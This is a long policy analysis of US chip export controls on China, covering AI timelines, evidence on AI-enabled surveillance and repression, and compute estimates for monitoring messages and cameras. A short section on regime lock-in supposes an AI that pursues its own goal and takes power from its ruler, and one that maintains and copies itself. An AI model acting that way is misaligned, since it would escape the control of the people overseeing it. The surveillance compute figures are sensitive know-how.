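If China becomes self-sufficient in chips three years sooner, someone who expects transformative AI early should expect the restrictions to lose a quarter of their benefit, while someone who expects it late should expect them to lose nearly half of a much smaller benefit. This is why critics who think transformative AI is decades away worry most about Chinese chipmaking.

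The loss is greater than the table shows if the tightening itself causes China to become self-sufficient earlier. In the middle view, AI arrives from 2032 to 2034 in 15% of cases, when the older controls would still have been limiting China if Washington had left them alone. The tightening would therefore help in 30% of cases and do harm in 15%, so it would be worthwhile only if the benefit in each case where it helps were more than half the harm in each case where it hurts.

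The example understates how much the controls would help if transformative AI arrived early. If it arrived in 2027, the controls already in force would still apply, and only the benefit of the new tightening would come late. A shortage that begins a year after arrival can still limit how widely a government uses the AI from then on. The arrival date matters most if, as Amodei hopes, a short lead at the right moment can become permanent.

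### Too late or futile

One objection to the controls is that they fail whether transformative AI arrives soon or late. If AI becomes transformative within a few years, decisions made now about factories cannot affect the outcome. TSMC's first Arizona factory took about five years from its announcement in 2020 to production. If AI develops gradually, the buyers who value chips most will get access to them, through smugglers or rented data centers if necessary, and models will spread everywhere. Countries would then benefit from using AI well, whoever made the chips.

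The first half of the objection is right about factories and machines, since a new ban on machines would do little about AI that arrives before 2030. It does not apply to chips, because a sales ban can change within a year who receives the chips that existing factories are already making. The second half does not account for the years between about 2028 and 2035, when China is unlikely to be self-sufficient and, in the middle view above, AI has a 45% chance of arriving.

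Controls on chips can also reduce and delay supplies without stopping them, even if some chips will always reach the highest bidder. Western sanctions haven't stopped Russia from selling oil, but in 2024 and 2025 it had to accept about $15 to $20 a barrel less than the world price. Chip controls should be easier to enforce than oil sanctions, since TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Remote access to chips weakens this argument, and how much now depends on the November 2026 rule.

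### Eight possible worlds and a supposed plateau

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser when the controls began, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the government, proposed a way to reason about such uncertainty. Their January 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, republished as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is built on three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, or will its progress be uneven and level off for a long time? Will breakthroughs be hard or easy to copy? Is China racing to build the best models, or does it plan to imitate them later? The answers combine into eight "worlds." The table gives the article's advice on export controls for the four in which China is racing.

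| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Tighten them as far as officials can enforce | Useful for buying time, but useless if China has its own alternative to American compute |
| Limited, uneven AI | Still valuable for slowing China | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful to the spread of American AI |

Sullivan and Feldman ask whether superintelligence is possible but not when it will come, though the date affects their answer. If superintelligence arrives in 2040, after China has learned to make its own chips, chip controls will be useless even though the stakes are as high as they could be. They recommend that officials choose the scenario they think most likely, prepare for the worst ones and revise the odds as evidence comes in.

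Brookings used this framework in February 2026 to defend President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales. It argued that AI progress had "hit a wall," with only modest gains on some benchmarks, and that future progress would come from useful applications. On this view, with no superintelligence expected, strict controls would mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market.

Later results contradict the claim of a plateau. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. METR found that progress at Anthropic sped up during the months when Brookings thought it had stalled. These results don't prove that superintelligence is near, but the claimed plateau is no longer a good reason to loosen controls.

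Brookings also draws a conclusion that Sullivan and Feldman do not, since in their framework controls remain valuable without superintelligence if China is racing and catching up is hard. Brookings makes a stronger point that does not depend on a plateau in AI progress. Chinese companies have kept producing capable models despite the controls, which suggests that catching up is fairly easy.

### Arrival and spread

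Ding has two objections to Anthropic's dates. The first is that AI companies keep pushing back their predictions. In January 2025, Amodei gave the date as 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 Anthropic was describing a contest in 2028. Ding calls the technology "always two years away from being two years away" and has heard similar predictions since 2017.

This is fair as a warning but too harsh on Amodei's record so far. Anthropic set its scenarios in 2028 without withdrawing his earlier forecast, and 2027 has not yet begun. If his prediction runs late in the same proportion as the company forecasts that Todd examined, such AI would arrive between 2026 and the early 2030s. Most of that range comes before China is likely to be self-sufficient. The AI Futures Project's changes are more troubling for policy, because no government could adjust a ban on machines to follow them. The project moved its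 dates about four years later and then most of the way back in less than twelve months, while such a ban takes five or six years to affect AI models.

Ding's second objection is that technologies spread slowly after they are invented. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that each took decades to spread through economies. Electricity also changed armies slowly, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. He expects AI to spread slowly for similar reasons. Three engineers at OpenAI who built a software product without writing any code by hand spent every Friday for a time cleaning up poor AI-written work. A whole army or economy would have far more to reorganize. Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the benefits of the controls shrink and the risk of hastening Chinese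 chipmaking grows.

A reader of ChinAI replied that Ding does not take seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself and advance enormously in a short time. METR's findings make that reply stronger than it was in May, when Ding wrote. But the findings concern research inside an AI company, where the people building the technology are also its most eager users. Faster research produces a capable model sooner, though it does much less to speed up retraining officers or rebuilding factories, unless the AI becomes good enough to do that work too.

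Which of the two dates matters more depends on the kind of misuse. A hacking unit can use a new model within weeks, so for cyberattacks the important date is when the model becomes available. The controls have a good chance of still limiting China then. Military power that depends on reorganizing an entire army may take until the late 2030s or longer to develop. By then China may well be making the chips it needs, in which case today's controls would have delayed only the early stages.

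## How authoritarian governments are expected to use advanced AI

Withholding chips from a government reduces misuse only if that government would have misused transformative AI. China's government already uses weaker AI to censor and watch its people, and there is fairly good evidence that this helps it keep control. Supporters of chip restrictions expect transformative AI to make repression worse by creating a state that no longer needs people to carry out its orders and that nobody can remove from power. This prediction is based mostly on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet.

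### Amodei's four tools

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, describes four uses of AI that could create or strengthen an autocracy:

- autonomous weapons, such as millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat a foreign army or follow every citizen at home;
- surveillance by AI that can break into almost any computer, read all of a country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so;
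- propaganda from a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and gradually shapes that person's opinions;
- strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck" that plans diplomacy, war and economic policy, and makes the other three tools more effective.

Of the four expected uses (surveillance, weapons, propaganda and strategic advice), only surveillance has much evidence behind it. On weapons, Anthropic reports that China's army is buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Ding replies in ChinAI that people have exaggerated AI's role in drones, and Amodei accepts that the drones in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. On propaganda, Amodei points to people who have fallen in love with chatbots or lost touch with reality while using them. Those people chose to use the chatbots, but a government would also have to persuade people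 who distrust it. Amodei gives no present-day example of strategic advice.

Amodei considers the Chinese Communist Party the greatest danger because China combines a strong AI industry with autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state. He ranks democracies with strong AI second. He ranks undemocratic countries that host large data centers third, since their governments could seize the chips and run advanced models they could not have built. The United States accepts some of this third risk through rules that favor chip sales to the United Arab Emirates.

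Amodei expects a break with the past mainly because rulers have depended on human enforcers, a dependence Anthropic also describes. Most people will only go so far in carrying out a ruler's orders. In 1989, the commander of China's 38th Group Army refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other officers obeyed, and the army crushed the protests. But a ruler who gives such an order cannot be sure how many officers will refuse. With an army of drones, he would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing to shoot.

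### What facial recognition did for Chinese police

The strongest evidence that AI helps an autocratic government concerns facial recognition, an older technology than the chatbot. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied its use in China, drawing on 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In about 28,000 of the contracts, police and other public security agencies bought from facial recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

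Beraja and colleagues first tested whether unrest leads police to buy facial recognition technology. They compared prefectures, the administrative level between province and county. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, the police bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the test using only the unrest predicted by local weather, which affects whether people protest but presumably gives police no other reason to buy software. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

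They then tested whether the technology reduced unrest by measuring how much unrest rose when the weather favored it. Comparing places with more and less of the technology would have been misleading, because police buy more where they expect trouble. In places with one standard deviation more facial recognition, the weather's effect was about a quarter smaller. With one standard deviation more of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras combined, it was less than half as large. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services.

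The result for facial recognition alone is statistically weak, meeting the usual 5% standard in only two of the four versions of the test. The result for facial recognition combined with cameras meets it in all four. Although the weather was random, the purchases were not, so other differences between the places could explain part of the effect. The results also do not show that unrest fell overall. In average weather, places with more of both technologies had more unrest, perhaps because police had bought the equipment in response to it. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

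### More repression or cheaper stability

Amodei's argument assumes that autocrats will repress more if AI lets them. That may not hold for a ruler who only wants to stay in power with as little effort as possible, and who might use AI to avoid the kind of brutality that provokes revolts. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) offers a theory of why even this ruler would become more repressive.

In Xu's theory, dictators cannot tell radical opponents from moderates who are merely dissatisfied, because both hide their views. They therefore spend on welfare and public services for everyone, which keeps the moderates from joining the radicals. Surveillance helps dictators find the radicals. Arresting them then costs less than keeping everyone content, so arrests rise and the government has less reason to spend on public services.

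Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police system that links population databases with identity checks and internet monitoring. If a blacklisted person buys a train ticket to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerts the local police, who can stop the journey. Counties got the system at different times, so Xu could compare those that had it with those that did not.

Counties in areas that finished the first phase by 2005 went on to spend 3.6% to 11.6% more on public security than other counties, depending on the method of comparison. In the second phase, about 660 counties and city districts installed networks of street cameras. Each county or district recorded about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, a large increase relative to the average of 0.13. Welfare spending and several public services also grew more slowly in places with the new surveillance, as the theory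 predicts.

The difference in political prisoners had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the surveillance, but the data do not show which explanation is right. If the first is right, arrests could fall just as a government's control became most complete, and a low number of prisoners would be poor evidence that the government was using AI with restraint.

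### From keywords to meaning

Xu's data end in 2017, before generative AI. The Golden Shield searched the internet for keywords, which people can avoid by inventing new slang. A language model can often work out what a message means even if it contains no keywords, so generative AI could improve surveillance more than the results from older systems suggest.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) think tank, examines China's use of these newer systems. It reports that the government is deploying AI throughout the criminal justice system, from policing and mass surveillance to "smart courts." The researchers also tested Chinese language models on 200 politically sensitive images and found that the models censored images as well as text. ASPI's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* concludes that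 the Communist Party already uses generative AI to deepen its repression.

On November 28, 2025, the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on controlling the internet and openly endorsed AI as a tool for doing so. The European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* reports that Chinese leaders were previously hesitant about AI but now encourage officials to use it in everything from agriculture to the courts.

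The evidence on generative AI is weaker than the evidence on facial recognition because it mostly documents what the government has deployed rather than how it affected people. The image test, for example, shows what Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss, but not whether the chatbots reduce protest. An advocacy group, the Human Rights Foundation, also sponsored the study, as its *HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post* (2025) discloses. The sponsorship is a reason to check the study's conclusions, but it does not make the documented uses doubtful.

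### How well AI can inform a ruler

Amodei expects surveillance to become accurate enough to find disloyal people before they act. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that this is impossible. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging people. A low threshold flags innocent people and makes them resentful, while a high one misses real opponents.

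Serious opponents are also rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a system that is 99% accurate in a population where one person in 10,000 is a real threat. Among a million people, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 threats but also 9,999 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a hundred would be a threat. If police used the system on all 1.4 billion people in China, they would have to investigate or ignore about 14 million false alarms.

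Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. This is true of a single test with fixed accuracy, but a government could test the flagged people again. If a second test is also 99% accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, it leaves 98 threats and 100 innocent people. A third such test leaves 97 threats and one innocent person. Police already do this kind of rechecking when they investigate a lead, and a capable AI could do it for everyone on the list.

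In practice the three tests would often make the same mistakes. Someone who jokes like an activist and has activist friends might fail all of them. A government would also struggle to check its results, especially if it was looking for people who had never expressed disagreement. It would discover an opponent it had missed only when that person acted, and it might never find out that it had punished someone loyal.

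The information that reaches the system may be false as well. Citizens use coded language and leave their phones at home, and local officials report what their superiors want to hear. During the covid pandemic, China gave people a green, yellow or red health code that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them from traveling to a protest about their frozen savings. This helped the officials, but Beijing could no longer rely on red codes to identify people who might be infected.

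AI that reads messages directly could make a ruler less dependent on such officials, but it would help less with citizens who have learned to pretend. In November 2022, protests against the covid restrictions broke out across China despite years of intense digital monitoring, and the government relaxed the restrictions within weeks. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* argues that surveillance can frighten people into silence, but can also give them an opportunity to coordinate protests if they have access to public information.

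These limits matter less to a ruler who does not mind punishing innocent people. A government willing to detain a large part of an ethnic minority, as China's has been in Xinjiang, does not need to know which members of that minority are disloyal. Xu notes that repression on this scale usually harms the ruler, because it damages the economy, provokes resistance and can split the leadership. AI would make such repression more attractive by reducing the danger from resistance, even if its judgments about individuals were poor.

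### Whether machines can replace the enforcers

The people who enforce a ruler's orders have several jobs, and AI has made very uneven progress in replacing them.

| Job | What existing AI does | What full replacement would take |
|---|---|---|
| Watching people | Recognizes known faces and filters text | Reading and understanding almost all communications |
| Deciding who is a threat | Suggests people for officers to investigate | Judgments that the ruler will act on without officers |
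| Using force | Helps to guide some drones | Weapons that can control a population without soldiers |

There is some evidence that facial recognition replaces people who watch the streets. Beraja and colleagues found that local police hired fewer officers in the year after they bought it, and that more of the new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. Police therefore needed fewer people on patrol but still needed people to interpret the results. China has also kept its local networks of people. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe how the government has merged digital technology with grassroots organizations.

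In Iran, existing AI has done little to replace the use of force. After the protests of 2022, the government installed AI-driven cameras to identify women who broke the dress code. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, women still defied the code, and millions of people joined an uprising in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

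This counts against the claim that surveillance alone makes a government safe, but it also supports Amodei's reasoning about what would happen if machines could use force. Rulers have long brought in foreign fighters to guard against their own soldiers siding with the crowd. Armed drones could serve the same purpose more reliably, and the government would not need an ally willing to send men.

The ruler would still have to trust the drones and whoever controls them. China's internet regulator requires large platforms to register algorithms that could influence public opinion, and the rules for generative AI call for human review of politically sensitive functions. These precautions suggest that the government doubts it can leave such decisions to machines. The government might drop some of them as AI becomes more reliable, since officials have accepted automation in other parts of policing.

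Dictators would still depend on human loyalty. AI would greatly reduce the number of people who could refuse an order, but those who remained would each have more power. If a few engineers could command a drone army, they could also use it to overthrow the ruler. Amodei worries about this concentration of power in democracies, with too few "fingers on the button." A dictator has the same reason to worry, and might divide control among rival agencies, as dictators have often done with their security forces.

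### Surveillance technology abroad

Governments that cannot build AI surveillance tools can buy them. In *Chinese Surveillance and AI*, Schneier (2025) quotes a summary of research by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), according to which China is the world's largest exporter of this technology. Anthropic claims that these exports have already helped foreign autocrats suppress dissent and entrench themselves.

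Repression at home seems to encourage the exports. Beraja and colleagues studied companies that won their first contract with police in areas of recent unrest. Within two years, these companies produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of almost 50%. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts give a company money and data, which help it build products it can sell elsewhere.

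China is one of several suppliers. The deals that Beraja and colleagues collected include a Huawei "safe city" project in Laos and sales by German and Israeli companies. If China had too few chips to supply its customers, some of them could buy from other sellers, and repression abroad would then fall by less than Chinese exports.

Ding also doubts that the technology spreads China's political system. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare this fear with the American hope that the internet would make autocracies democratic. The internet did not make China, Russia or Iran democratic, and Yoo and Mueller see no more reason to think that a state-controlled version would increase repression by governments "that have not already embraced authoritarianism."

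Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a Chinese camera system will turn a democracy into a dictatorship. But it has little bearing on customers that are already dictatorships, which worry Anthropic most. A government that wants to repress its people can do so more effectively with better equipment, whatever the seller's values.

A foreign buyer may gain less from surveillance technology than the results from China suggest. Facial recognition worked best there with high-resolution cameras, and the Golden Shield relied on detailed population databases and police who could act on its alerts. A poorer state may buy the software but lack the rest. Transformative AI could supply some of the missing skill, for example by organizing incomplete records, so future exports might matter more than today's. This is an inference, however, and a list of sales doesn't measure how much any buyer's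 repression changed.

### Could AI make a regime permanent?

The claim that AI could lock in an authoritarian regime is much stronger than the claim that it could make repression more effective. Autocracies can fall when the ruler dies and his successors quarrel, when insiders stage a coup, when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, when the economy collapses or when a foreign power intervenes. A locked-in regime would need to close off nearly all of these possibilities permanently.

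AI could in principle help an authoritarian ruler counter several threats to his power. Surveillance could expose a plot before it had many members, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse orders. AI workers could keep the economy running during a strike, and a strong military could deter foreign governments. The regime might even outlast the ruler, who could instruct the AI to enforce his policies and choose his successors after his death. The AI could continue for as long as its machines ran, and it could maintain them itself. Backup copies could replace any system that failed or was altered.

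AI would have to reduce a regime's risk of falling much more to lock it in than to prolong its rule. Suppose a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year. Its chance of surviving for a century is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If AI cuts the yearly risk by a quarter, to 1.5%, the chance of surviving a century rises to about 22%. If AI cuts the risk to 0.2%, it rises to about 82%. Facial recognition reduced weather-driven unrest by about a quarter, but most unrest does not threaten a regime. No effect observed so far comes close to the tenfold reduction in the last example.

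One objection is that a ruler would need AI that follows his instructions for decades, in situations he did not foresee, without making changes he would have rejected, and nobody yet knows how to build such a system. If the AI misunderstood him or pursued some other goal, he would lose power to it. The result might still be a permanent dictatorship, but not the one he had planned, and a cautious ruler might hesitate to take that risk.

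Another objection is that a regime with no opposition can make disastrous mistakes because people are afraid to report them, and the longer it lasts, the more chances it has to make one. This is a serious problem for a government that relies on officials who fear for their careers, but probably less of one if the government can use AI to study the economy directly. How much the objection matters depends on whether rulers would let their AI report bad news.

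The risk that one country will use AI to coerce others is the part of the argument most directly relevant to the chip controls. Amodei argues that only AI of comparable strength could defend a country against autonomous weapons or AI-led cyberattacks. He doubts that nuclear weapons would be enough, since AI might locate the submarines that carry them or disable the satellites that detect a launch. On this reasoning, keeping China's AI behind would help protect other countries from coercion.

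Restricting China's access to advanced computing would not necessarily protect people inside China. Amodei warns that even if several powers had equally strong AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own. A lag of a year or two would not prevent this once China's AI was strong enough to replace the police and soldiers. To prevent lock-in, the controls would have to keep the government's AI below that level or give other countries time to find another way to stop it.

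## How much compute repression needs

The compute needed for repression ranges from almost none to more than China has. A chip shortage would hardly affect the censorship and face recognition that Chinese police already use, and it would not stop the government from using a language model to read every private message in the country. But it could limit a system meant to interpret the footage from every camera.

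The table ranks seven uses by the number of AI chips they would need, assuming chips like the H100 that perform 400 trillion operations a second. The scales and results are illustrative.

| Use | Scale assumed | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering keywords and images | 14 billion pictures a day | Fewer than 100 |
| Recognizing faces | Street cameras and checkpoints | Few, because cameras and consumer graphics cards can do much of the work |
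| Cyber operations | 10,000 AI hackers working around the clock | 100 |
| Reading messages | Every message in China | 3,200 |
| Training a frontier model | As much compute as GPT-5, over three months | 21,000 |
| Running AI agents | One for every 100 people in China | 140,000 |
| Understanding video | 500 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds | 5 million |

Ordinary processors can match keywords. If a small image filter needs 10 billion operations per picture, one AI chip could in theory check about 3.5 billion pictures a day. Face recognition also uses small models, which can run inside the camera. Hikvision and Dahua, China's two largest camera makers, already had face recognition cameras with Huawei AI chips in 2019, according to the Security Industry Association's *Impact Expected From Commerce Department’s Rules on Largest Chinese Video Surveillance* (2019).

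Following people the police already know takes little AI. An Associated Press investigation (Fortune, 2025) describes a rural Chinese family whose train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, messages and calls all go to the government. More than a dozen cameras surround their house. When they try to travel to Beijing, masked men seize them, often before they leave. Like the Golden Shield, this system depends mainly on linked databases and police officers.

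The figures for hackers and agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) assume a model with 100 billion parameters. One chip can run about 100 copies of it. A hacking unit would gain more from a better model than from more chips. Agents would need a large share of chips only in enormous numbers. Running one around the clock for each person in China would take 14 million chips. A propaganda chatbot that exchanged 10,000 tokens a day with every citizen would take about 81,000 chips, because it would run only during conversations.

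### Reading every message

Suppose each of China's 1.4 billion people sends 50 messages a day of 40 tokens each. That makes 2.8 trillion tokens a day. A model with 20 billion parameters needs about 40 billion operations per token, so one chip can process 10,000 tokens a second, or 864 million a day. Processing all the messages would therefore take about 3,200 chips.

This is about 0.4% of China's official total compute in mid-2025. At recent H200 prices, the chips would cost $80 million to $100 million. The government could use Chinese chips instead. If Huawei's Ascend 910C has 60% of the performance of an H100, about 5,400 of them would be enough, less than 3% of the lowest estimate of Huawei's output in 2025.

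The number of messages and their length are guesses, but if the true volume were ten times as high, the job would still take only about 4% of that official total. A message such as "see you there" may mean nothing without the conversation before it, so more careful reading would take more compute. If the model reread each person's last 30 days of messages every day, it would need about 97,000 chips. China could spare that many too, though other users would notice the loss.

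### Watching every camera

*Hardwired Repression* (Kondi 2026), a study of data centers in Xinjiang, cites an estimate that China has 700 million face recognition cameras. This calculation uses a more cautious 500 million. If a model examines one frame from each camera every ten seconds and needs 1,000 tokens to represent each frame, the cameras would produce about 4,300 trillion tokens a day. One chip could follow 100 cameras, so the whole system would need 5 million chips, more than six times China's official total in mid-2025. With 700 million cameras, it would need 7 million.

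This is much more compute than recognizing faces requires. It would be enough to run a general model that could notice, for example, several people handing out leaflets on a street corner. The next table shows how different choices change the two estimates.

| Change | Chips for messages | Chips for video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,200 | 5 million |
| Use a model with 100 billion parameters | 16,000 | 25 million |
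| Use a model with 2 billion parameters | 320 | 500,000 |
| Check a tenth of the material | 320 | 500,000 |
| Check everything with the 2-billion model and the most suspicious 1% with the 100-billion model | 490 | 750,000 |
| Wait three years while costs fall threefold a year | 120 | 185,000 |
| Reread 30 days of messages, or examine one frame a second | 97,000 | 50 million |

China would have enough chips for every version of the message estimate, with or without the controls. Most versions of the video estimate would require a large share of its chips or exceed its supply, so a shortage could determine whether it has enough for video.

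A government could also concentrate on the people it fears most. Xinjiang has about 26 million people. If its share of China's cameras matched its share of the population, watching all of those cameras at the original rate would take about 93,000 chips. The region probably has more cameras per person than the rest of China, which would raise the number. Still, a chip shortage that prevents a government from closely watching the whole country could leave it enough chips to watch one persecuted minority.

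As models come to need less compute, the government would eventually be able to cover the whole country. Suppose the controls leave China with one million chips instead of four million, and the government uses a tenth of them for video. If the compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls threefold a year and the number of chips stays the same, the government could run the original system in about 3.6 years with the controls and 2.3 years without them, a delay of about 15 months. The delay would be longer if the controls also kept China's supply from growing.

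### What police in Xinjiang bought

The best-documented surveillance center in Xinjiang is the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center, which has used Intel and Nvidia chips since it opened in 2016. *How China's Intrusive Surveillance Runs On US AI Technology* (Low, 2020) reproduces a *New York Times* investigation of it by Paul Mozur and Don Clark. By 2018 the center's computers could connect to 10,000 video feeds but analyze only 1,000 at once. In 2019 it installed Nvidia's V100, then an advanced AI chip, and its computer rose to 135th on a list of the world's fastest. Sugon, the Chinese company behind the center, says the surveillance systems proved ineffective and that it switched the computers to other work. But in September 2020, state media still described the center as processing video and images for managing cities.

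The center had to choose which feeds to analyze, as a government short of chips would. Its computing needs were still tiny compared with the national video estimate. *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent*, by IPVM, a research company that covers video surveillance, found at least eight Chinese police projects that specified Intel and Nvidia chips for software that detects Uyghurs. Other buyers used far weaker hardware. Police in two Xinjiang counties bought surveillance systems in 2019 that ran on lower-level Intel chips, according to Mozur and Clark.

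In October 2024, a vocational school in Yanqi, one of those two counties, ordered a "smart campus" system for about $113,000. Kondi reports that it includes 15 Hikvision face recognition terminals, each of which can store 50,000 faces and identify someone in less than 0.2 seconds. Ten desktop computers with Nvidia consumer graphics cards help process the images. When a student breaks curfew, the system sends an alert with the student's photograph and details. The graphics cards are too weak to fall under the AI chip controls.

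Kondi works for C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates security threats. C4ADS (2026) concludes that the controls do not adequately cover the technology China uses for surveillance. Kondi searched about 420,000 projects approved in Xinjiang for mentions of data centers, but chose the school for its links to a paramilitary organization and warns readers not to generalize from it. The contract still shows that a school can track students' meals, movements and curfews without restricted chips.

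Some planned data centers are much larger. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg investigated 39 planned in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai, whose developers expected to use more than 115,000 H100 or H200 chips. Three percent of those chips would be enough to read every message in China. But the developers did not explain in their plans how they would get the chips, and at least one intended to rent its chips to a commercial AI company. The plans are not evidence of a surveillance program on that scale.

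Chips may not be the main limit on surveillance today. The online magazine ChinaFile analyzed some 76,000 Chinese government notices about buying surveillance technology, dated from 2004 to May 2020, and found that authorities had only partly succeeded in coordinating their millions of cameras and other equipment. More chips would add little to a police force's surveillance if its camera feeds never reached the computers that could analyze them.

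### What the army bought

Chinese military purchases of AI chips in public records are also small. CSET's *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, nearly all of American design. Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 military and government records for WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses. It found that later export controls caused "friction and shortages" but that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) kept getting advanced American chips. According to Tom's Hardware, military units sought such chips about 500 times.

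Individual orders remain small. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that one army laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to model how objects appear to infrared and electromagnetic sensors. The Wire China found that contracts between Nvidia's Chinese partners and blacklisted or military-linked buyers averaged about $250,000. At $40,000 of server value per chip, that would pay for about six chips, and some of the contracts may not have included Nvidia products.

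Chinese universities and research institutes also buy restricted chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) counted at least 56, worth $1.7 million, that they bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers often hid the chips in large orders with many other products. One purchase was a face recognition server for a university for ethnic minorities, which said the server was for a "smart classroom."

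These counts do not measure how much compute the army has. They leave out secret purchases, and some of the requested chips may never have been delivered. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot judge the scale of use. But the records show how hard it is to stop small orders. CSET concluded that restrictions on particular buyers are probably not enough, because the army often buys finished AI systems from companies and universities that use American chips. Limiting China's total supply avoids that problem, but small orders would still be hard to stop.

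### The 2019 blacklist

The closest thing to a real test of withholding technology from surveillance began in October 2019. Turkel's *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race* describes it as the first time the United States restricted exports to Chinese organizations explicitly over human rights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies, including Hikvision, Dahua and the face recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. Suppliers needed a license to send them anything covered by US export rules, even an ordinary processor, and officials would refuse most applications by default.

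The blacklist therefore covered many more products than the later chip controls, but only for 28 buyers. CSIS's *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition* pointed out that the blacklist's effect would depend on how strictly officials enforced it. They had already given Huawei's suppliers a general license that let them continue much of their business with the company.

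Hikvision's general manager told reporters that the company had spent two years preparing for US sanctions and had reduced its reliance on American components, according to Gadgets 360. That July, it had told investors that it was stockpiling parts because switching suppliers would take time (IPVM's *Hikvision Lobbying Against And Preparing For Potential US Sanctions*). After the listing, most of its American suppliers kept doing business with it within the rules, TechCentral reported. Before the listing, IPVM's *US Considers Sanctions Against Hikvision and Dahua* had predicted that sanctions would harm both companies' AI products but not cause a collapse, since manufacturers can generally make networked cameras without American core components.

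The China Project's *‘Apocalyptic’* was more pessimistic, calling the stockpiles a temporary solution and describing wariness among investors, including doubts about Megvii's planned share sale. A year later, Feng and Xue (2020) found in *China’s AI unicorns aim to reduce reliance on government surveillance business* that the loss of American supplies had hurt SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu less than people first feared. By then, the companies were more concerned with finding customers outside government surveillance.

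The police adapted as well. The police bureau of Kizilsu prefecture bought a computing platform that used servers with Intel chips in April 2020, six months after the United States blacklisted the bureau. The school in Yanqi ordered its Hikvision terminals and its Intel and Nvidia parts five years after the listing. The police bureau of the paramilitary organization that runs the school is also on the list.

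No study appears to have measured whether the listings reduced surveillance in Xinjiang. The later purchases show that surveillance continued, but some projects may have cost more, started later or worked less well. The blacklist is also an imperfect guide to the effects of chip controls, because many companies made the components Hikvision needed to replace, whereas few can make advanced AI chips in large numbers. This case is good evidence that export restrictions cannot stop face recognition, but much weaker evidence about whether they could stop systems that would need millions of chips.

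### Who goes without

Even a severe national shortage of chips need not affect the police or army. Suppose again that the controls leave China with one million chips instead of four million, and that its police and army want 100,000. They could get all 100,000 either way. The controls would cut what is left for companies and consumers by 77%, from 3.9 million chips to 900,000. The police and army would be forced to give something up only if they wanted more than a million chips.

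The Chinese government has the power to set such priorities. It already decides which companies may import H200s, though taking chips from companies would be harder than approving imports. Counties and cities also pay for much of their own police equipment. If scarcity drove up the price of computing, a poor county might postpone a video surveillance system while Beijing's security agencies bought whatever they wanted. A shortage could therefore slow the spread of expensive surveillance even if it never affected the most important users.

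Anthropic's own *2028* paper gives another reason to doubt that chip scarcity protects people from repression. It warns that the Chinese Communist Party could make up for weaker models by integrating them into its security apparatus faster than democracies integrate theirs. Giving the police first claim on scarce chips would be one way to do this.

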